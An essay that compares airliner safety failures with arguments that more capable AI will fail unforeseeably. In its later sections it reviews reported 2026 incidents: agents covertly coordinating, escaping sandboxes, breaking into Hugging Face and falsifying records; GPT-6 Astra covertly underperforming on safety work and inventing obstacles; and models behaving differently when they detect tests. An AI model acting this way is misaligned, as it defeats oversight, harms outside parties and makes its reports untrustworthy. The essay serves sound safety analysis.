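To be 95 per cent confident that the mean time between failures, T, is at least a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. Ten aircraft flying day and night would take 34,000 years to do this. Engineers instead combine tests of parts with assumptions. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, provided that their failures are independent. Failures were not independent in the 787's battery, where one failing cell caused the rest to fail.

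Downer calls an accident "rational" when it results from a reasonable but wrong belief. He argues that tests will always miss some of these beliefs, so it is also rational to expect some accidents. On his account, the industry became safe by studying its failures for decades and keeping to "a consistent and stable jetliner design paradigm". Makers delayed or gave up attractive new materials and layouts so that the lessons from old aircraft would still apply to new ones.

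Regulators could not fully enforce this. They could demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but they always had to judge which modifications counted as light. The 737 MAX is an example of this difficulty, though Downer attributes its crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and a decline in Boeing's engineering culture.

That classification exposes a weakness in the theory. If a failure in a novel aircraft counts as a rational accident and a failure in a familiar one counts as bad management, almost no accident could be evidence against the value of stable designs. Downer needs a way to decide which accidents were avoidable without relying on how familiar the aircraft was.

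### The case for testing and regulation

The rival view is that airliners are safe because makers analyse and test them thoroughly and regulators check the work. Its supporters can blame the 787's battery failures on a badly applied process. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the investigation had found deficiencies in the design and certification processes "that should have prevented an outcome like ...".

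The earlier cases give this view some support. De Havilland could have tested an unused cabin, or tried taking off with the nose too high. Lockheed could have weakened an engine mount on its wind-tunnel model, as it did with NASA after the crashes. None of these tests required billions of hours. The failures were also not rare once the aircraft were in service. Downer's argument from extreme rarity does not explain the two Comet losses of 1954, which came within the fleet's first 25,000 hours.

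But someone has to think of the right test. NASA and Lockheed tested weakened mounts only after two Electras had lost their wings, and the FAA wrote the rule about broken mounts four years later. Because so many of the rules followed accidents, it is hard to separate the effects of experience and regulation on safety.

Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by giving experienced engineers the plans of past designs whose fates they did not know, and asking which tests they would run. If the engineers regularly chose tests that would have exposed the faults, better testing could have prevented more of these accidents than Downer supposes. His account would gain support if they chose sensible tests that missed the faults. Famous aircraft such as the Comet would not be suitable, because engineers already know what happened to them.

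Researchers could also compare the accident records of new and established airliner types approved under the same rules. If long service experience makes airliners safe, new types should have more failures than established ones at first and improve as their flying hours build up. If safety comes mostly from testing, new types should be about as safe from the start. They would have to separate faults in the aircraft from the crews' unfamiliarity with it, which is difficult, as the Electra's hard landings show.

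The 787's carbon-fibre fuselage is already a test of this kind. It departs from the stable design that Downer thinks essential, and its record so far is good. But the fleet has flown only tens of millions of hours, far short of the three billion needed to show that a failure happens as rarely as once in a billion hours.

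## The argument that more capable AI will fail in unforeseen ways

De Havilland put more stress on its cabins than earlier makers had, and metal fatigue destroyed one after 1,290 flights. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to fail in a similar way as it becomes more capable. Developers train a modern AI model, adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until it does well on a huge range of examples and tasks, rather than writing it line by line. Alignment is the work of making such a model pursue the aims its developers intend. These researchers worry that alignment methods that work on one generation of models will fail on a much more capable one, and that nobody will know until it happens.

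The argument has four premises:

1. A capability jump, meaning a rise in what AI systems can do that is large compared with earlier steps, activates failure modes that were absent or harmless in weaker systems.
2. Tests on weaker systems, or on capable ones kept in isolation, do not reveal these failure modes.
3. The first clear evidence of them therefore comes when people use the system.
4. At some level of capability the failure is irretrievable, so nobody can correct the system and try again.

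The best-known versions of the argument use space probes, war and human evolution as examples. The Comet also fits most of it:

| Premise | The Comet |
|---|---|
| New conditions activate a failure mode | Higher stress made fatigue cracks dangerous within about 1,300 flights |
| Tests do not reveal it | A preloaded section of cabin lasted 18,000 pressure cycles |
| The first clear evidence comes in use | The Elba aircraft broke up before anyone knew that a cabin could fail so early |
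| The failure is irretrievable | No counterpart: BOAC stopped the flights, and a stronger Comet entered service in 1958 |

The Comet is therefore relevant only to the first three premises, and it gives only limited support to the second, because the Farnborough tank test revealed the danger within a few weeks. The argument about AI depends on the stronger claim that no test anyone is likely to run will reveal the danger in time.

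The case for alarm needs both a failure that nobody can undo and a good reason to expect one. If only the first three premises are true, AI may develop much as aviation did, with fatal accidents, investigations and better rules. The fourth premise alone is not alarming either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that if a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, someone who sipped from it could not learn from the mistake. People drink anyway, because the water is almost certainly safe.

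### Yudkowsky on irretrievable failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he called this chance the "first critical try". He returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) because he thought many people in AI safety had misunderstood him. Much of the essay is about two spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars.

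The Viking 1 lander had worked on the Martian surface for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had foreseen that something might go wrong, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions from Earth. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

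NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. It stopped communicating 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators had to infer the cause, and their best explanation was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth could reproduce 11 months of slow leakage without gravity.

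Yudkowsky uses the two cases to distinguish inaccessibility from novelty. Viking 1 was a familiar machine by 1982, but nobody could reach it to repair it, and the only remote method of correction was also open to error. The Mars Observer was out of reach too, but its main problem was that nobody had flown that spacecraft on that mission before. The Comet was novel but accessible, since it landed every few hours and mechanics could have taken the cabin apart if they had known where to look.

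His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built from 1929 to prevent a sudden German attack. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to respond. In 1940 the Germans crossed it quickly enough to defeat France, and the French had no opportunity to build a better line. Yudkowsky calls this danger ruin, because the failure destroys the means of trying again. The example also complicates his case, because commanders had discounted a warning from French war games about the Ardennes, and because the German plan was also a single attempt, yet it succeeded.

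Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would combine all these dangers. Developers can learn only from experiments that people survive, so they must experiment on systems too weak to defeat humanity. If such a system reasons well, it may behave because it can tell that rebellion would fail. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. An honest person and a patient thief would both return the ten dollars, so more loans of the same size would not help much.

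Slower progress would not solve this problem. The Mars Observer crossed the distance to Mars gradually, and it still failed. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, adds that the argument does not depend on AI improving itself at explosive speed.

Yudkowsky also thinks that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly and prepared for years. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not explain them. He argues that good engineers know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that cures ageing would say no, because scientists do not yet know what a working one would look like.

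The examples show that careful people with good theories can still miss a fatal fault in a new system, but they do not establish how likely this is with AI. Yudkowsky asserts that the change from a safely tested AI to a superintelligence will be much larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, but he mostly ridicules the opposite view. He acknowledges that NASA could build more probes after losing the Mars Observer. The people who had staked their careers on it had only one attempt, but humanity survived to learn from the loss. His claim that AI is different depends on further arguments about what a superintelligence could do.

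### Soares's "sharp left turn"

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), had already suggested why the first premise might be true. He expects that at some point an AI system will begin to generalise very well, succeeding in situations far from those in its training. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its alignment will not.

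His main evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and the apes it produced felt hunger and sexual desire. Those drives served reproduction well enough while apes could not reason about it. Humans eventually could, but they kept the drives and invented contraception instead of aiming to have as many descendants as possible. Meanwhile, their intelligence carried over to tasks that selection had never rewarded, such as building rockets.

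Soares attributes the difference to what training rewards. Accurate beliefs and good planning help with almost any task, so many kinds of training push a system towards them. Nothing comparable pushes a system towards the aims its developers prefer, because it can plan equally well for many different aims. Most aims also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve them afterwards.

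He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to follow goals written in English and to let an operator remove them from a game. They also avoid stripping the landscape bare in the building game *Minecraft* and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes much more capable and is no longer willing to be shut down. OpenMind was overconfident, as de Havilland was after the test at 2P. The cabin was strong and the AI systems did behave well in the games, but neither result measured what would matter later.

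Soares admits a difficulty with this argument. If good behaviour in weaker systems counts for little, people who doubt the sharp left turn may go on doubting it until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might also do so, but he does not specify the levels. Engineers can also be right to discount a successful test, such as the Elba aircraft's last pressure check, but in that case they could name a better one, repeated loading of a whole cabin. Soares's argument would be easier to assess if he had also named a better test.

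The evolutionary evidence is also disputed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a weak comparison because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the comparison with animal breeding. If people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he thinks those traits would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour, though perhaps not far beyond it. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, presents the case that alignment may generalise further than capability, but its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much freedom AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them.

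A new capability can also expose a missing safeguard without any change in a system's aims. The steam pump that Thomas Savery patented in 1698 needed no brakes. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without them in 1769 and reportedly ran it into a wall. Adding brakes was a simple remedy. People who compare this with AI worry that an equally simple fault might appear in a system powerful enough to prevent its repair. Developers could then cause a disaster even if alignment were fairly easy and they needed only a few more attempts to solve it.

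### How much weaker systems can teach

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures. They can also try to meet standards for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He sees no reason for developers to apply methods that work at low intelligence to a far more intelligent system in one drastic step, because they can keep training and correcting a system as its abilities grow.

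He also doubts that an AI could conceal its full abilities until it was ready to take over. Training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out systems that hold back. People should therefore see other AIs do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design revolutionary technology.

Christiano thinks that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps abruptly. He also thinks companies will probably be able to sell useful products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures may not force them to solve it. In his view, researchers have the means to learn about failures in advance, but institutions may not use them. De Havilland was in a similar position in 1952, when it could have tested an unused cabin but no accident had yet forced it to.

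Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection in 2022, adding that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. He restated his position in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay. Marks thinks there is some chance of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work with weaker systems beforehand can substantially reduce that chance. How much this work helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

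Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied the value of experiments. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, and without that knowledge the Mars Observer would have failed sooner, but it had not learned enough to prevent the failure. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people still disagree about how much of what they learn from weaker AI will apply to stronger AI. Yudkowsky's essay does not settle this.

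A simple calculation shows why the quantity matters. Suppose that a new level of capability brings several dangerous failure modes, and that work on weaker systems has dealt with each of them with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is that probability multiplied by itself once for each failure mode:

| Chance that earlier work has dealt with each failure mode | Chance that none remains out of two | Chance that none remains out of ten |
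|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

If the middle row is correct, people can learn most of what they need from weaker systems. That would still not be enough if there are ten failure modes. Nobody has measured either number for AI, and a remaining failure mode might do only limited harm.

Christiano's hope also depends on what people measure as capability rises. If aircraft makers had increased cabin stress by 10 per cent at a time, starting with a cabin that lasted 20,000 flights, the next three cabins would have lasted about 12,400, 7,700 and 4,800 flights on Withey's fifth-power fit. Airlines that retired every aircraft after 5,000 flights would have seen no cabin burst until the third increase. A maker that tested each new cabin until it broke would have found that the first increase shortened cabin life by more than a third. Small steps therefore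 help much more if somebody measures the shrinking margin than if everyone waits for a failure.

Sometimes there may be no margin to measure. One reply to Yudkowsky describes a nuclear bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere. Exploding bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful does not make the full-sized bomb safer unless the small explosions show how close the atmosphere is to igniting. People who rely on gradual progress in AI therefore need a warning sign before the dangerous failure. Clumsy attempts at deception could be one, but if developers train away only the deception they can detect, undetected deception may remain.

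### Whether an irretrievable failure has to be possible

Carlsmith examines the fourth premise by asking when AI systems would first be able to disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety would depend on what the systems chose to do. He considers several ways this could happen and how hard each would be to prevent.

A single AI agent might become strong enough to take over alone. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough to resist any one system. But the obvious way to resist a superintelligent hacker is to use another superintelligent system for defence, and the two systems might then be able to take over together. People could make that harder by limiting how AI systems communicate, or by relying on simpler tools whose workings they can check.

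Cutting off communication would not help if many systems sought power separately at about the same time. A war or natural disaster might give them all the same opportunity, or one system's attempt might prompt others to follow. If the attempts were spread over a long period, people would have more time to stop each one. Carlsmith therefore thinks people may be able to rule out an irretrievable failure by a single AI, but he is less hopeful about groups.

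He also notes that people sometimes succeed at complicated tasks, such as the Moon landing, on the first attempt by practising in similar situations where less is at stake. He thinks the worry about AI comes mainly from the belief that such practice will not be similar enough to the real situation, especially if AI systems work against the people testing them.

There may also be more than one critical try. A long reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay argues that each generation of AI will help to build the next, so people may have to succeed several times. If the chance of disaster at each try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is:

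(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to align a new generation of AI carries a one-in-three risk of failure, the chance of surviving two attempts is 44 per cent, and the chance of surviving ten is under 2 per cent. But if each success halves the risk at the next attempt, the chance of surviving an unlimited number is about 47 per cent. The long-run danger therefore depends heavily on whether each aligned generation makes the next one easier to align. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the starting risk.

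The same reply suggests that developers could make a try less critical by testing a system in very realistic conditions, or by adding enough monitoring that a failure would not be catastrophic. Its author expects competition to leave too little time for either. In war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI systems warned company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the leaders overruled them. War games are weak evidence, because the players may act out what they already expect. But these illustrate a real difference from 1954, when BOAC could stop flying Comets without fearing that a rival's Comet would put it out of business.

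Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more doubtful about the argument as a whole. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it well. Factories installed electric motors long before they gained much from them, since owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. People adopt new methods even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, and safety concerns limited how quickly that driving could expand.

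Their examples support the first half of the argument, perhaps more strongly than they intended. The medical software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the checks it had information that depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. De Havilland's test of a preloaded cabin misled the company in a similar way, because the test included a condition that was absent in service. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved strangely in long conversations that its developers had apparently not expected anyone to have.

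These failures were correctable, which is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They also cite the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new safeguards, including automatic halts to trading. If people adopt AI slowly for dangerous uses, they should have many chances to learn from failures in this way.

Slow adoption in hospitals does not guarantee slow adoption everywhere. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for a medical regulator or for factories to change their layout. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk comes mainly from deployment and less from progress in methods. But a developer's internal use is also deployment, and Yudkowsky and others expect the most dangerous systems to appear there first. Christiano thinks AI could go from having a large effect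 on the world to transforming it within years, or even months. The case for gradual adaptation is strongest for products that many separate organisations have to approve and learn to use.

### The Wright brothers

People who favour learning by experiment also have an example from aviation. Orville and Wilbur Wright began work on flight after the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal lost control of his glider and fell to his death. They decided to solve the problem of control before adding an engine. Sometimes they flew their gliders like kites, so that a crash would hurt nobody. When they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand. Their better-funded rival Samuel Langley concentrated on power, and his last aircraft crashed into the water.

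The Wrights could not rely on theory because the published tables of aerodynamic data were wrong, so they had to experiment. They were careful, but in 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration for the US Army, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Advocates of the Wrights' approach see it as a model for developing a dangerous technology carefully without a perfect theory.

One response to this example is that the Wrights learned most of what they needed without flying a powered aircraft. They studied birds, flew kites and built a wind tunnel to test small wings. AI researchers would need similarly cheap and safe experiments that reveal how a dangerous system will behave. The water tank tests at Farnborough did this for the Comet, but only after investigators had learned from the crashes what to test.

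A second response is that an aircraft does not try to mislead its makers. The comparison would hold only if the Wrights had needed to worry that aircraft might fly safely until people depended on them and then all crash deliberately. Some critics of this response say that AI models have shown too little sign of seeking power to justify treating them as opponents. Evidence from current models can inform that dispute, though Soares would give little weight to good behaviour in a system that could not yet gain by misbehaving.

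### How AI differs from aircraft

The Comet's cabin cracked in the Farnborough tank as it would have in the air, apart from differences in the loads. An AI model, however, may behave differently when its inputs suggest that someone is testing it. Aircraft software would pose a similar problem if it had a hidden setting that affected the controls, and engineers had to switch it on during tests and off when passengers were aboard. Engineers would then learn little about real flights from a good test result.

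A thousand trials without bad behaviour would normally suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a true rate below about 0.3 per cent, by the same reasoning that applies to failure-free hours in aircraft. But if the model recognises 990 of the trials as tests, and behaves well in those whatever it would do elsewhere, only the other ten are informative. Ten good results are compatible, at the same confidence level, with a rate of bad behaviour as high as 26 per cent.

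This difference makes the second premise more plausible for AI than it was for the Comet. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to distinguish from real use, but they also have to know whether they have succeeded. An AI's behaviour might also change without deception. An AI running a large research programme with thousands of copies of itself would meet ideas and arguments that no short test had included, and might come to act on different aims.

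Developers also understand AI models less well than engineers understood the Comet. Hall could estimate the stress at a window corner because engineers knew how metal carries a load. People can examine and test most of an aircraft's many parts separately, but an AI system may consist mainly of one very large model whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. Making it safe is therefore more like protecting a company from a dishonest employee than checking an aircraft.

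Poor understanding also strengthens the second premise, because developers cannot easily calculate where a new model is close to failing. Better interpretability could change this. If researchers could see a model planning to deceive them, they might stop it before it did harm. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about interpretability research.

The low cost of copying software counts against this argument because it makes AI models easier to test than aircraft. Testing a complete Comet used up an expensive aircraft, and the result applied only loosely to the rest of the fleet because individual aircraft varied. A developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model and restore each one to its original state between tests. After finding a fault, the developer can change the model and repeat the same tests within hours or days.

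These advantages weaken the second premise for any failure that appears in a reproducible situation. They help less if the model can detect that it is being tested, because every copy could detect it too. A new model also differs from the last in many ways at once, so earlier test results may not apply to it.

AI models are easy to copy, which makes ordinary faults easier to correct but could make the worst failures harder to contain. Comet cabins varied in strength, so the weaker ones failed first, and BOAC stopped the flights while most of the others were still intact. If every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, they may all fail when the same circumstances arise, without a weaker copy failing first as a warning. A model that escaped its developer's control could also spread by copying itself.

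Unlike an aircraft cabin, AI can help researchers find faults in AI. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research overall, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He adds that in most fields, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Marks likewise lists useful work by weaker systems as one of the preparations that could reduce the risk from stronger ones.

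Yudkowsky mocks this plan by imagining French officers who kidnap a German infant and raise him, hoping he will tell them how to defeat Germany when he is old enough to know but too young to lie. People who take the plan seriously raise other objections. AI may speed up work on capability more than alignment, because progress in capability is easier to measure. An AI good enough to solve alignment may also need to be well aligned already, or its advice could be wrong in ways that people cannot detect.

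How much AI help reduces the danger therefore depends on whether people can check the work. If an AI finds an input that makes another model misbehave, researchers can test that input themselves, but they have no equally direct test of an AI's report that a superintelligence will remain safe. Using a second AI to check the first would add less protection than it seems to if both were trained similarly, just as a second inspector may miss the same crack as the first.

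## What has failed in more capable AI models, and how developers responded

Developers have now built enough generations of AI models to check the argument about novelty against real failures. Most of the serious failures in 2026 involved agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by running programs and using other tools. No failure so far has been impossible to recover from, so these failures provide evidence about only the first three premises: that a jump in capability brings new kinds of failure, that tests miss them, and that the first clear evidence of them appears when the models are in use.

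### Whether capability jumps

Researchers disagreed early on about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. The smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, could do almost no arithmetic, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could do some.

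Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had created many of these jumps. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵. As p increases from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the score rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth.

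That dispute is over, but both sides had a point that matters for safety. Smooth improvement makes an ability easier to forecast if somebody measures the right quantity. But danger often depends on completing a whole task. If an agent needs 20 successful steps in a row to break into a computer, and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in 82 per cent.

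*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that capabilities began to rise faster around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of the paper's four measures showed no change, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about its figures, this length used to double about every seven months, but among recent models it doubled about every three and a half. If a developer releases a model every six months, each one can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the last under the older trend, and 3.3 times as long under the newer one.

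In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas would have suggested a slowdown.

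This doesn't mean that ability grew seven times as fast. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal gains in prediction may not be equal gains in ability, and that two measures may show the same acceleration because they share a flaw. Still, the evidence makes it likely that the steps between models have grown, though it doesn't show whether new failures came with them.

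### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

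The trouble had begun two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | left notes for one another in a shared software store and reached the internet through it | an internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
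| 26–27 June | gained administrator access to the store and probed the internal network | on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | overloaded the store until it failed | took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages | had restarted its tests on 7 July |
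| 10–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | did not yet know |
| 13–19 July | took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |

Staff noticed the first signs about six weeks before the break-in, whereas the Comet's designers had no such early signs to learn from. The on-call staff identified the agents' improvised message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand its importance.

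OpenAI's restart on 7 July resembles the Comet's return to service after Elba. Both times, engineers had dealt with the faults they knew about but left a more general danger in place. The second Comet broke up 16 days after flights resumed, and the agents took about a day to find a new way out. OpenAI had less excuse than the Abell Committee, which never saw evidence of the real cause.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

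The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scoring program worked. Early reports had said that they wanted the test's solutions, but they had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes. They tried to deceive the scoring program because they expected it to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so none of this could have raised their scores.

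Many of the tasks were also impossible. ExploitGym estimates that agents cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of the targets through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they took greater risks the longer they worked.

Testing agents one at a time could easily have missed the most worrying behaviour. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack.

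The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all small and apparently experimental. These were meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but investigators rely on the same records.

### How new the failure was

Earlier models had shown this failure in a broad sense. For at least a decade, AI systems have found unintended ways to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, compares the incident with the typical case known six months earlier, in which a single agent altered the tests it had to pass. More than a thousand agents cooperating for days on ways to undermine the scoring was new to her. She had not expected the scale, the message boards, the agents' motives,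 their willingness to help one another or the falsified records.

Other people had expected something like it, though only in outline. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong wrote that people had long predicted clever, deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals. The same person had not accurately predicted the details, such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own runs. Like Nevil Shute's novel as a warning about the Comet, a prediction that general gives people a reason to watch, but not enough detail to choose a test.

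OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model that it never meant to release. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on this model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. These shares don't show how much more likely the internal model was to misbehave, because they also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. The internal model was comparable in scale to Sol, so the failure did not require a much larger model. OpenAI points instead to the model's training and the large amount of reasoning the agents did.

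When OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs that produced the internal model, it found that agents had increasingly communicated without authorisation, searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools as training went on. The training had rewarded some of this cheating. This evidence only partly supports the second premise, because measurable warning signs existed before the attack, but nobody had measured the trend and acted on it.

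Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the earlier cheating to an AI takeover, though this is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for that distance. She expects that within about six months, agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that later agents may hide their tracks too well for there to be another clear warning. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, which fits the motives METR found. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because an agent that tries too hard can still break into other people's computers.

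### A failure that the previous model did not show

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the incident, provides a clearer case of a new failure. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they described it as capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so tests on Sol would not have revealed the problem in advance.

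Researchers had anticipated that models might hide their abilities, which they call sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could hide selected abilities when told to. In most discussions of the danger, a model does this to seem harmless, but Astra's drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases.

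The discovery fits the third premise fairly well. Staff noticed the problem while using the model, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Christiano had argued that training should weed out systems that hold back, because it rewards impressive work. This result is some evidence against his argument, though he was discussing a system that hides its abilities until it can take over, and Astra only did some of its work badly. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

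Astra appeared much better than Sol on the failure that OpenAI already knew about. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and that Astra never did. A developer can correct a known failure and still release a model that has a different one. Astra's result is also only as reliable as the test, which Astra may have recognised.

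### Tests that gave the wrong impression

Training can make a safety test less informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments testing its older Claude models on fictional dilemmas that tempted them to misbehave. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better and reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

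This is the closest parallel to the preloaded cabin. De Havilland's high pressures strengthened the metal for the fatigue test that followed, and training on similar cases prepared the model for the test without improving its conduct more widely. De Havilland was misled because its specimen differed from the aircraft it sold, whereas an AI company can test exactly the model it releases and still be misled, because the model has learned to do well on one kind of case. The remedy is similar in both cases. Engineers needed a cabin that nobody had pressurised to 2P, and Kutasov and colleagues found the problem with audits that the training had not imitated.

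Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but faulty settings had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

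In these cases the fault began in the test equipment, and the test itself did the damage. The Farnborough engineers filled their cabin with water so that a burst would be harmless. A sandbox should likewise make failures harmless, but a capable agent may find a way out of it or, as in these cases, have an open connection from the start. The failures also cast doubt on what such tests measure, because if a model takes more risks when it believes that nothing is real, it may look more dangerous in a test than it would be in ordinary use.

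There is some evidence against that excuse. In a separate test in July, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. When the UK government's AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and said the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their conduct had improved.

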